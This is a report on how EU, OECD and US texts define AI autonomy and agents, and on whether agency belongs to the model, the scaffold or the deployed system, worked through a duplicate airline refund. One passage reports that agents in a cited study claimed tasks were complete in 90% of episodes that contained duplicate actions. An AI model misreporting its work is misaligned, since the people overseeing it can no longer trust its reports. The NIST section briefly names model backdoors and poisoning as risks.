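# Legal definitions of AI autonomy, and whether agency belongs to the model, the scaffold or the deployed system

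## Models, scaffolds and deployed systems

An AI agent is a computer system that plans a task and carries it out by taking actions with effects outside itself, such as editing files, sending email or moving money. Its central part is a model, now usually a large language model. This is a neural network that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn one piece of text into another. Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the scaffold, or harness. It sends the model input, carries out the actions specified in the output and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. A company that puts an agent to work then adds its own permissions, data, instructions and human checks. The deployed system consists of the model, the scaffold and these additions.

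The parts of an AI agent often come from different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that nearly all run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models. When a business builds its agent on another company's platform, the index calls the result a joint product of the two, and neither can fully see or control what the other contributed. This creates a legal difficulty, because laws and standards identify AI with words such as "autonomy" and "adaptiveness" but seldom define an agent, and a duty that a law places on "the system" must be applied to some company's part of it.

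### What the scaffold adds

A language model alone has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops, as *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains. Its output may contain a request to search a database, but the request is only text until another program acts on it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore holds that a language model becomes an agent only with infrastructure that supplies at least memory and tools.

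de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a longer list of what that infrastructure must contain, and tests each item by taking it away. Without a loop, the model answers once. Without an interface to tools, it can neither observe nor change anything. Without some management of its input, old results pile up until they degrade the model's work. And without control mechanisms (limits, or checks in ordinary code that do not rely on the model's obedience), nobody can tell whether the system did what its report claims. This last requirement is more doubtful than the others. A scaffold with no checks at all can still move money, and it would be odd for a definition to exclude the most dangerous designs.

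Usage is not settled either. Hugging Face separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions and memory handling) from the harness (the code that calls the model and executes its requests), while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines a harness as the software scaffolding around a model. This report uses "scaffold" for both. The boundary between the scaffold and the deployed system matters more for law. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and places rules such as "flag any expense over a hundred dollars" in the harness. If the company using the agent chose that figure, the rule belongs just as well to the deployed system. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, reserves "AI system" for the combination of model, harness and application that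 a user encounters.

### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps work for an agent that answers an airline's customers.

A customer writes that the airline cancelled a flight and asks for a refund. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note of the current permissions and the customer's message. The model processes this as a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text) and generates new ones. The output is either a message to the customer or a tool request in a fixed format, such as the name of the refund tool with a booking number and an amount. No money moves until the scaffold recognises the format, applies any permissions and calls the payment service. The scaffold then appends the request and the service's reply to the prompt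 and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single customer message, and it ends when the model generates a message to the customer instead of another request.

Codex resends the entire history with every call to the model, so no call relies on memory of an earlier one. The model works only from its training and what the scaffold puts in the prompt. If a payment service never replies and the scaffold records this as "error", the next prompt won't show that the payment may have gone through.

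The weights normally stay fixed after release until the developer ships a new version. Nearly everything else can change in use. The context, which is the text the model receives, grows with each pass, and when it nears the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. Some agents also have long-term memory, which the scaffold stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions. Outside suppliers of tools can change which ones they offer during a conversation. Users can change permissions too. In Anthropic's Claude apps, they can set an action to run always, only with approval, or never.

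The rule about weights has exceptions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model on live users' reactions, tests the result and releases new weights as often as every five hours. The weights still change between releases and not during a conversation, but a customer who uses the product in the morning and evening may well be using two different models.

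### The refund example

Suppose the airline's agent combines one company's model with another company's scaffold, and the airline owes a customer €400. The model generates a refund request and the payment service pays, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. The scaffold writes an error into the prompt without checking whether a payment already exists, so the model generates the request again. The airline has set no cap on payments, and this repeats until the service has paid five times. The airline has then paid €2,000 on a €400 debt and lost €1,600.

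Each of the three parts could have prevented the loss. The model could have requested a list of past refunds on the booking before repeating the payment, though whether it does so depends largely on how its developer trained it. The scaffold could have run that check itself. The airline could have capped refunds at the ticket price or required an employee to approve a second one.

How much weight each possibility deserves depends on what the timeout means. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three cases: the call failed, it is still running, or it finished and the result is not yet visible. A retry is right in the first case and produces a duplicate in the other two. Payment companies have a remedy that works whichever case holds. The software making the request attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, and reuses it on every retry. Under Stripe's *Idempotent requests*,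 the service saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result to any repeat, so the money goes out once. The protection can lapse after 24 hours, when Stripe may delete the key. A scaffold can do some of this work. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a layer that sends such a key with every attempt. Where the service does not accept keys, the layer retries only after confirming that the action has not yet succeeded, which leaves a small window in which duplicates can still occur.

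In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested where the remedy works best by running nine recent models through 25,930 episodes in simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Li injected faults and compared the outcome with a record of what the services had actually done. The simulated refund tool ignores repeats, so the figures come from other actions. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the stronger models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying; two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still under way, checking found no sign of it, and the stronger models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

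Li proves that more careful checking does not solve the case of the slow request. Any procedure that relies on checking alone, and always finishes the job within some time *T* when the first request is lost, must resend before *T*. If the first request is instead slow and arrives after *T* plus any delay in the records, every check up to *T* returns the same result as if the request had been lost. The procedure therefore resends, and the customer gets paid twice. Checking alone can prevent this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Keys do much better. Once every service in the simulation accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

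Li also reports that the scaffold barely matters, since three commercial scaffolds and a bare one gave nearly the same rates with the same models. This finding applies only to those products, which Li restricted where possible to the simulation's own tools. Elsewhere in the study, software that belongs in a scaffold had a considerable effect. A layer that silently retried failed calls cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A layer that attached keys, used with services that accepted them, raised the share to 99%.

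The fault in the refund case therefore depends on whether each payment had finished when the next request went out, which nobody at the airline could see at the time. If it had, checking the records would have stopped the loss, and both the model and the scaffold failed to check them. If it had not, checking would have been useless and the missing key caused the loss, which also implicates the payment service. The airline's cap works in either case, provided it counts attempts and not just confirmed payments. The airline could not have relied on the agent's own account either, because Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

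An error can also depend on both the model and the scaffold. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a retry and displayed an invalid one beside it. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, used the valid key in all 40 trials under either label. If a company wrote the misleading label into its scaffold, the company and the model's developer could fairly blame each other, since either a better model or a better label would have avoided the problem.

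### Senses of "agent"

In everyday speech, an agent is a person or thing that acts or produces an effect, such as a travel agent or a cleaning agent. Engineers use the word in a similar way. Hugging Face traces the term to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action.

Philosophers usually require more of an agent. On a common account, an agent acts for reasons, which means it has beliefs and aims and acts intentionally because of them. Some philosophers follow an approach popularised by Daniel Dennett and count something as an agent if attributing beliefs and aims to it predicts its behaviour well. Staufer and colleagues take no position in this dispute. They use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, and by "autonomy" they mean automation without a human in the loop, not an independent will.

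In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with that person's authority, and the role carries duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that most of the law on delegation presumes a legally recognised actor on each side. A human refunds clerk would be an agent in all these senses. The airline's software is an agent in the everyday sense and perhaps in Dennett's, but under that presumption it is not one in law. "The agent paid the refund five times" can therefore describe the event accurately without settling who owes the €1,600.

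### Three jobs for a definition

A legal definition may set what a law covers, grade the risk of what it covers, or help determine who is responsible for harm. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a bad definition ties duties to the wrong features of the technology, requires unsuitable tests, and steers liability towards companies that do not control the risk.

People need to be able to tell in advance whether a law covers a system. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the United States in 2026, would cover consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously. The EU AI Act has no separate definition of an agent and covers agents as "AI systems". To decide coverage, it may be enough to ask whether a model runs in a loop with tools. The refund agent met that test before anything went wrong.

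The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* suggests sorting systems by level of autonomy, degree of adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Osmond and Jego object to levels of autonomy altogether. They treat autonomy as a structural change, from a single call to the model to a repeating loop, that a system has either made or not. That may be right as engineering, but a test for a loop cannot distinguish degrees of risk. They also trace the danger to permissions and access to tools, which can be wide or narrow. The refund agent with a €50 cap is less hazardous than the same agent with no cap, though the model, scaffold and loop are identical.

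Assigning responsibility requires facts about the companies involved, and neither of the other tasks provides them. A finding that the refund agent was "highly autonomous" establishes that no employee approved the payments, but a court dividing the €1,600 would still have to determine which company could have attached a key and which of them knew that there was no cap.

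## Autonomy in the EU AI Act and the OECD definition

The European Union's AI Act applies to software that meets its definition of an "AI system", and autonomy is one of the conditions. The Act takes most of that definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which adopted its version in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The OECD wanted a shared vocabulary for policy. In *What is AI?*, it describes a continuum between AI and other software with "no clear red line", and accepts that governments may need to add criteria when applying the definition in a particular setting. The EU uses much the same words to decide which software a binding law covers, so companies now need a clear line between AI and other software, which the OECD chose not to draw.

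| Text | Autonomy | Objectives | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | A separate sentence: "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Human-defined" | Absent: the system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | A separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "Explicit or implicit" | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
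| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Part of the definition: a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Explicit or implicit" | Same words as the OECD's 2023 text |
| AI Act, recital 12 | "Some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and some capability to operate without human intervention | May differ from the purpose for which the provider intends the system | The key difference between AI and software that runs on rules written solely by people |

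The OECD's 2019 sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that some AI systems have more autonomy than others, or that a single system's level of autonomy changes over time. The OECD ruled out the second reading by rewriting the sentence to begin with "Different AI systems". The older phrase appeared in the European Commission's original proposal for the Act, reproduced by EU Monitor, in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law and guide courts in reading it. By the end of the negotiations it was part of the definition. The Council of the European Union (2024), in its note *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, explained that the negotiators had changed the definition "to align it more closely" with the OECD's work. They copied the OECD's new clause on inference word for word but kept the phrase on autonomy that the OECD had just dropped.

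An AI agent's autonomy can sometimes change over time, which is the reading that the OECD ruled out. If an airline requires an employee to approve every refund in January and drops the requirement in February, the same system then has more autonomy. The Act covers the system in both months, so the ambiguity doesn't affect coverage.

The position of the phrase matters more. In both OECD versions the sentence about autonomy only describes how AI systems differ, and a system with no autonomy at all could still satisfy the sentence before it, which does the defining. Article 3(1) makes autonomy a condition. Read literally, it is an odd one, because "varying levels" sets no minimum and zero is a level. Recital 12 supplies the minimum with the words "some degree". (Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, since a system only "may" exhibit it.)

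The OECD also defines "autonomy" a little more broadly than the EU does, as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated a task to it. Recital 12 mentions only action when describing autonomy, and puts learning during use under adaptiveness. A music recommender that retrains itself on its listeners' choices is therefore more autonomous in the OECD's sense than one that does not, even if both only suggest songs.

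### The Commission's threshold

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to explain how the definition applies. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (final version July 2025) do this, and paragraphs 14 to 21 cover autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

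The Commission describes a scale from fully manual operation to operation with no human involvement, and only the manual end falls outside the definition. Paragraph 17 excludes systems designed to operate "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention", while under paragraph 20 any system with "some reasonable degree of independence" meets the autonomy condition. The Commission added the word "reasonable", which is not in recital 12, and does not say how to measure it.

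Paragraph 18 contains the test that decides most cases. A system that needs a person to type in its input can still have enough independence if it can generate an output that is neither controlled by hand nor "explicitly and exactly specified by a human". For example, the Commission says that an expert system, a program that applies knowledge encoded by human specialists, passes if it can turn a person's input into a recommendation on its own. The test therefore concerns only the step from input to output, so it doesn't matter who starts the system or whether anyone reads the output before it takes effect. Because Article 3(1) refers to what a system is "designed" to do, a company probably can't escape the Act by telling its staff to check every output.

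The rest of the passage adds less than it seems to. Paragraph 17 says that human involvement can be indirect, for example through automated controls that people use to delegate or supervise. If such supervision counted as "full manual involvement", a closely watched agent would fall outside the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the expert system in the next paragraph. The remark makes sense only as a description of the forms human involvement can take. Paragraph 19 links autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its environment rather than to any particular technique, but a pocket calculator also takes input from its environment and returns output to it.

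In paragraph 21, the Commission tells providers (the companies that develop a system and market it, or put it into service, under their own name) to consider how autonomous the system is when they plan human oversight and other measures against risk. The degree of autonomy matters for these measures, whereas almost any amount meets the autonomy requirement for coverage.

### Four systems at the threshold

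A spreadsheet macro, which is a stored list of operations, should pass the autonomy test, under which a system has autonomy if no human specifies its output exactly. An airline clerk might write a macro that fills in the refund due on each cancelled booking. The clerk specified the rule but, with ten thousand bookings, has never seen most of the results. If a human must specify the result itself to remove autonomy, the macro has autonomy. If specifying the rule is enough, the macro has none, but neither does an expert system whose rules all come from people, and the Commission accepts that expert systems pass the test. The macro is still not an AI system under the Act, because it does not infer. The Commission classes ordinary spreadsheet software as "basic data processing", which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling.

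The AI Act treats two kinds of spam filter differently although they have the same autonomy. The Commission describes one that developers train on emails people have labelled as spam or not spam, and that then sorts new messages by the patterns it has learned. Nobody specifies how to classify each new message, so the filter has autonomy, and it also infers, because it derived its method from data. An older kind of filter deletes every message that contains a word from a list typed in by an administrator. It acts just as independently, since neither filter waits for anyone before it acts on a message, but recital 12 excludes it because it is "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons".

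A chatbot built on a language model is a clear case of paragraph 18 because it does nothing until a person types, and nobody specifies its reply. By contrast, when a customer presses a button marked "Refunds" in the menu bot on an older website, the bot displays an answer that someone wrote word for word and attached to that button. If any everyday software fails the autonomy test, this bot does, though it would also fail the inference test.

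The refund agent easily meets the autonomy requirement, because no person chooses the contents of its payment requests. It would also meet it if an employee had to approve each payment, if the airline capped payments at €50, or if the model only drafted a request for a clerk to enter by hand. The chatbot meets the requirement for the same reason, although it can only write to a customer and the agent can pay the customer five times.

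### Autonomy and inference

In all of these cases, the inference requirement alone would have led to the same result. Under Article 3(1), a system infers if it works out from its input how to generate an output. In that case no human has specified the output exactly, which is all that paragraph 18 requires for autonomy. A system that infers will therefore nearly always have autonomy, but many systems with autonomy, such as the macro and the word-list filter, do not infer. The Commission nearly concedes this in paragraph 15, where it writes that the two notions "go hand in hand" and that the capacity to infer is "key to bring about" a system's autonomy.

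Recital 12 supports the same conclusion. It excludes software that uses human-written rules "to automatically execute operations". Such software already has some independence from people, and if the autonomy condition excluded it, the legislators would not have needed a separate ground for doing so.

There may be an exception, because the Commission does not require every element of the definition to be present both while a developer builds a system and while people use it, and it places "infers how to generate outputs" mainly in the building phase. Suppose a bank trains a model to score loan applicants, prints the resulting table of points, and has its clerks add up each applicant's points on a calculator. A machine derived the table, so inference took place during building, but a person carries out every step in use, so the arrangement arguably fails the autonomy condition. A court might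 instead hold that a printed table and a calculator are not an AI system at all. If the bank put the table into a web form that added up the points, the software would generate the score by itself and the exception would no longer apply.

Because the autonomy condition excludes so little, the definition has to rely on inference to separate AI from other software, and that line is hard to draw. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, says the autonomy condition excludes systems with full manual involvement, but warns that deciding whether a given tool infers "will be complex". This is partly because the Commission excludes some systems that it says can infer. They include machine learning that speeds up established methods of optimisation or physics simulation, and programs whose performance a basic statistical rule could match.

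The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticises the reasons for these exclusions in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission treats a method's use "for many years" as a sign of basic data processing, but the ICCL answers that a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers. It also argues that the Commission's reasoning contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. The ICCL is right about the recital's wording. The Commission's exclusions make better sense as an attempt to keep harmless statistics outside the Act than as an interpretation of "infers".

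The OECD and the Commission appear to disagree about whether chess programs are AI systems, though their definitions share the inference clause. The Commission discusses a chess program that uses minimax (a search through possible moves and the opponent's best replies) under the heading of systems outside the definition. Yet it also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference. The OECD gives IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of a hand-built AI system, and credits its good moves to its ability to reason about how the game could continue. Deep Blue used a search of the same family as minimax. It could find moves without anyone approving them, so an autonomy test cannot settle the disagreement.

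### The lawyers' objections and the Commission's reasons

Much of this criticism dates from February 2025, when the European Commission (2025) published the first version of the guidelines. The passages the critics quoted are still in the July text.

In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters complains that autonomy should be a key concept but seems to come from philosophy and has no technical meaning. It describes the combination of "varying levels" of autonomy and adaptiveness that a system "may" show as "vagueness on top of vagueness". The threshold in paragraph 18, however, is much closer to plain automation than to anything a philosopher would call autonomy. Linklaters also objects that most programs run automatically once written, and gives the example of its own article, which was written in Word with no continuing help from Microsoft. The example is weak because the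 relevant person is the user, who chooses each letter, and a word processor with its automatic features switched off is about as close to fully manual as software gets. The objection still holds, because the macro illustrates it without this flaw.

Linklaters would have preferred a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI. That would be easier to apply, but recital 12 expressly includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" alongside machine learning, and the Commission can't use non-binding guidelines to exclude what the legislators included. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* makes the more modest complaint that the guidelines are not practical enough for an organisation to assess its own position with legal certainty.

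The Commission argues that AI systems are too varied for an exhaustive list, so each system should be assessed on its own characteristics and the definition should not be applied "mechanically". Recital 12 supports this approach by calling for flexibility to keep up with rapid technical change, but it also calls for legal certainty, and the two aims conflict. In *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, the law firm CMS concludes from the resulting definition that the legislature wanted to commit itself only to "the absolute minimum".

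A low threshold for autonomy also makes the Act harder to evade, an advantage the Commission does not mention. If the Act covered only systems that act without human approval, a welfare office could take its scoring software outside the law by having an official click "accept" on each recommendation, even if the official never disagreed with one. Under the current threshold, the software is covered because it generates the recommendations, whether or not an official must approve them.

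The definition's breadth also matters less than it might, because meeting the definition triggers few duties by itself. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which concentrates on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and some transparency duties. Linklaters therefore calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep". It thinks the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to count as AI under any interpretation, so the definition's vagueness would have little practical effect.

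That is probably true of agents built on large language models. It is less convincing for simple tools in sensitive settings. The ICCL gives the example of software that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to evaluate who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Act lists this use as high-risk, although the technique is old and simple. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines names logistic regression among the methods whose improvement or acceleration falls outside the definition. The ICCL argues from paragraph 45 that logistic regression falls within the definition whenever it shapes decisions about people. Whether the high-risk rules apply to an office running such software depends on which reading is correct, and the software's degree of autonomy does not help decide between them.

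### AI agents and agentic AI in the OECD's 2026 paper

In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto. The paper collects existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI", maps them onto the elements of the general definition, and treats the two terms as related but distinct. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the difference. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and pursue it over a long period with minimal supervision. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, likewise finds collaboration among multiple agents in every definition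 of agentic AI it compares. By these definitions, the refund agent is an AI agent. It would become part of an agentic AI system if, for example, it passed disputed claims to a second agent that negotiated with the customer's bank.

PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a marketing trade press article on the paper, reports that all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and that the outputs are usually actions. Autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not always, inference tends to be implicit, and only four sources mention data or input. This emphasis is nearly the reverse of the AI Act's, which relies on inference to distinguish AI systems from other software and whose autonomy criterion excludes almost nothing.

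These counts show which features writers mention, which may not be the features that distinguish an agent. All 18 sources mention outputs, but every AI system has outputs by definition, so they cannot distinguish an agent from a spam filter. The OECD's own description of an agent can also fit a trained spam filter. The filter perceives incoming mail and acts on it by moving messages, with a degree of autonomy and towards a specific goal. If it keeps learning from the messages that users mark as junk, it also adapts. It uses no tools, but the description requires them only "as needed". To exclude the filter, the description would have to require tools or a plan with several steps.

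The paper is more useful on degrees. PPC Land reports four levels of "action autonomy", which fit the refund agent well:

| Level | The OECD's description | The refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The system recommends, and only a human decides whether to act | It tells a clerk that €400 seems to be due |
| Low | The system proposes an action and proceeds if a human approves | It prepares the payment and waits for a click |
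| Medium | The system acts unless a human steps in | It pays while an employee watches a list of payments |
| High | The system acts without human involvement | It pays and nobody watches |

All four versions pass the AI Act's test. The scale reflects differences in risk that the Act's threshold doesn't, although its upper levels differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. For example, if the agent sends five payments within a minute, an employee who checks the list every hour protects the airline no better than having nobody check it.

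The OECD also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which a thermostat has. Agency, in PPC Land's account, involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. This is closer to the narrow sense of "autonomy" used by the international standards body ISO, which is a system's ability to change its own goals or field of use without outside intervention. It is unclear whether the refund agent has agency. The airline gave it the goal of settling claims, but the model may generate intermediate goals, such as finding out whether an earlier payment went through. The OECD's article on the general definition says that some AI systems "develop implicit sub-objectives", although a human is always at the origin of the process. The OECD's distinction does not settle whether a sub-objective is enough for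 agency.

The paper has not ended the dispute over terms. *Agentic AI* (2026), published by the French data protection authority CNIL six months later, still reports no universally accepted definition of either expression. The OECD presents its paper as the start of a longer project and leaves for later the technical architecture of agents, a classification by features such as access to tools, and accountability. NICT's *Agentic AI Project* describes follow-up work in Tokyo on how people use these systems.

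The OECD deliberately leaves liability to national law. Its general definition attributes objectives, outputs and autonomy to "the system", but its explanatory material identifies the model as the core component that makes inferences. In the refund case, the model's developer therefore supplies the component that makes inferences, while the airline sets the level of action autonomy by deciding whether an employee must approve each payment.

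## Autonomy and agents in United States law and guidance

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act, and no single definition on which most duties depend. Congress, federal agencies and the states have written definitions for separate purposes, such as organising research, approving weapons and securing software. Only some of these definitions mention autonomy, and the meaning of the term varies among them. The main federal texts on agents date from 2026, and none yet binds a company.

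### General definitions of AI

The main federal definition of AI is in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research. The definition imposes no duties by itself, but other texts adopt it, including President Trump's January 2025 order on AI in the Federal Register (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary technical standards, uses a different definition in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. California has its own definition, which a 2024 law, AB 2885, added to several state codes.

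| Text | What counts as AI | Mention of autonomy | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" | None | Statute, effective in its own chapter and wherever another text adopts it |
| NIST's framework | An "engineered or machine-based system" that generates such outputs for a given set of objectives | A separate sentence: AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Voluntary |
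| California's AB 2885 | An "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Part of the definition: the system "varies in its level of autonomy" | Statute, effective in the state laws that use it |

Congress took the first sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition but replaced the second, which concerned autonomy, with three steps. An AI system uses its inputs to perceive an environment, abstracts what it perceives into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and uses those models to formulate "options for information or action". The word "automated" is the closest the statute comes to autonomy, and it describes how the system builds its models, not whether anyone approves the result. A trained spam filter should qualify, but the word-list filter and the spreadsheet macro probably do not, because neither derives a model. An expert system whose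 rules all come from people is doubtful for the same reason, although the European Commission accepts such systems as AI.

The refund agent qualifies whether or not an employee approves its payments. But the three steps end when the system formulates an option for action, and in an agent the scaffold then carries out that option. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the U.S. Code reprints, went further by defining a model as "a component of an information system" and an AI system as anything that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the order that followed defines AI but not models or AI systems.

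An older federal definition, which Congress included in a 2018 defence act, does refer to independence from people. It lists several kinds of AI, one of which is a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience. A closely supervised system therefore still qualifies if it can learn from experience.

The 2020 Act also told NIST to write its risk framework. In that framework's definition of AI, NIST dropped "human-defined" and restored the OECD's sentence on autonomy, which describes AI systems without excluding any. California, like the EU, made autonomy part of the definition itself. Its phrase "a system that varies in its level of autonomy" literally means one system whose level changes, an ambiguity that the OECD had removed. A court is unlikely to require such a change, so the phrase probably excludes nothing,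 and inference is again the test that distinguishes AI from other software. California's AB 316 uses the same definition and stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. The state's frontier-model law places its duties on the developers of large models.

A September 2026 executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order keeps the section 9401(3) definition for now and changes no statute. A trained spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence in federal usage. Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal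 agencies*, and some agencies still write "AI". The definition itself may also change, because the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

### Autonomy as a single act: Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses a much narrower idea of autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because the definition specifies which act must happen without a person, it needs no scale of autonomy. It also does not require AI, so a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles under fixed rules can meet it.

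The directive covers a weapon that can fire without further input, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous. The classification depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

The directive binds the department and its staff but creates no duties for companies in general. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It excludes mines and cyber capabilities, so it does not cover all autonomous machines even within the department.

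This approach suits a regulator who knows in advance which act is dangerous. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a system that can choose and pay a claim without further action by an employee. Every other act an agent might perform, such as deleting files or signing contracts, would need a separate test.

### NIST's description of an agent

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is not binding, but it contains the clearest federal account of an agent's parts. It states that an agent system consists of "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software". The scaffolding gives the model tools to take "a range of discretionary actions", and a larger system may contain several sub-agents and software that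 coordinates them. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for agent systems, whereas the OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together.

NIST calls the actions "autonomous" without defining the word, but its exclusions give some idea of the meaning. The request leaves out chatbots, including those that look up documents before answering, if they "are not orchestrated to act autonomously". The scaffold does the orchestrating, so under this wording the same model can be part of an autonomous system in one product and not in another. Human oversight is a separate matter, since NIST writes that agent systems "can be deployed with little to no human oversight", which allows for agents that people watch closely.

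The request is also limited to systems that can affect "external state", which NIST explains as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A payment is such a change. An agent that searches the airline's records for an hour and then advises a clerk makes none, however many times its loop runs. The versions of the refund agent that the OECD's scale distinguishes therefore come out differently under the EU, NIST and Defense Department tests:

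| Version of the refund agent | AI Act's autonomy condition | NIST's scope | Directive 3000.09's test, applied to payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It advises, and a clerk enters the payment | Met | Outside | Not autonomous |
| It pays after a clerk clicks "approve" | Met | Inside | Not autonomous |
| It pays while an employee watches and can stop it | Met | Inside | Autonomous |
| It pays and nobody watches | Met | Inside | Autonomous |

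The "approve" version still seems to be in scope, because NIST lists "approvals for consequential actions" among the controls for agent systems, and it would make little sense to list a control that took a system out of scope. This could be disputed, because a payment that a person must click to approve is arguably not an autonomous action.

The test of persistent change works less well for leaks. If the agent shows one customer's passport number to another, it may not change any record, but nobody can undo the disclosure. NIST includes threats to confidentiality among the risks it asks about, so it can hardly have meant to exclude such cases. The test also depends on what counts as part of the system. A false note in the agent's long-term memory is a change inside the system, and it becomes NIST's concern only if it could lead to an action outside.

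NIST describes an agent as a whole system but concentrates on risks from the model within it. It asks about attacks on the model through poisoned training data or hostile text, models with deliberately hidden backdoors, and models that behave harmfully without any tampering. It sets aside weaknesses that agents share with ordinary software. The duplicate refunds involve both kinds of weakness. Losing a confirmation is an old problem in payment software, but a model that requests the payment again without checking arguably fits NIST's third risk, because it threatens the integrity of the airline's accounts.

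The request sorts possible controls into three groups, and the remedies for the duplicate refunds include one of each kind:

- Model-level controls change the model's behaviour, for example by making it more resistant to hostile instructions. Training it to check for past refunds would belong here.
- Agent system-level controls include prompts, monitoring and limits on data or tools. A scaffold that attached an idempotency key to each payment would be one.
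- Human oversight controls include approvals, the management of sensitive data and network permissions. An employee's approval of a second refund would count.

These groups correspond roughly to the model, the scaffold and the airline's additions, but the last group's name is misleading because it includes network permissions, which work even when no human is watching. The organisation using the agent usually sets the items in that group. The airline's missing cap on refunds is hard to place, because NIST puts limits on tools at system level, but the airline would choose the figure.

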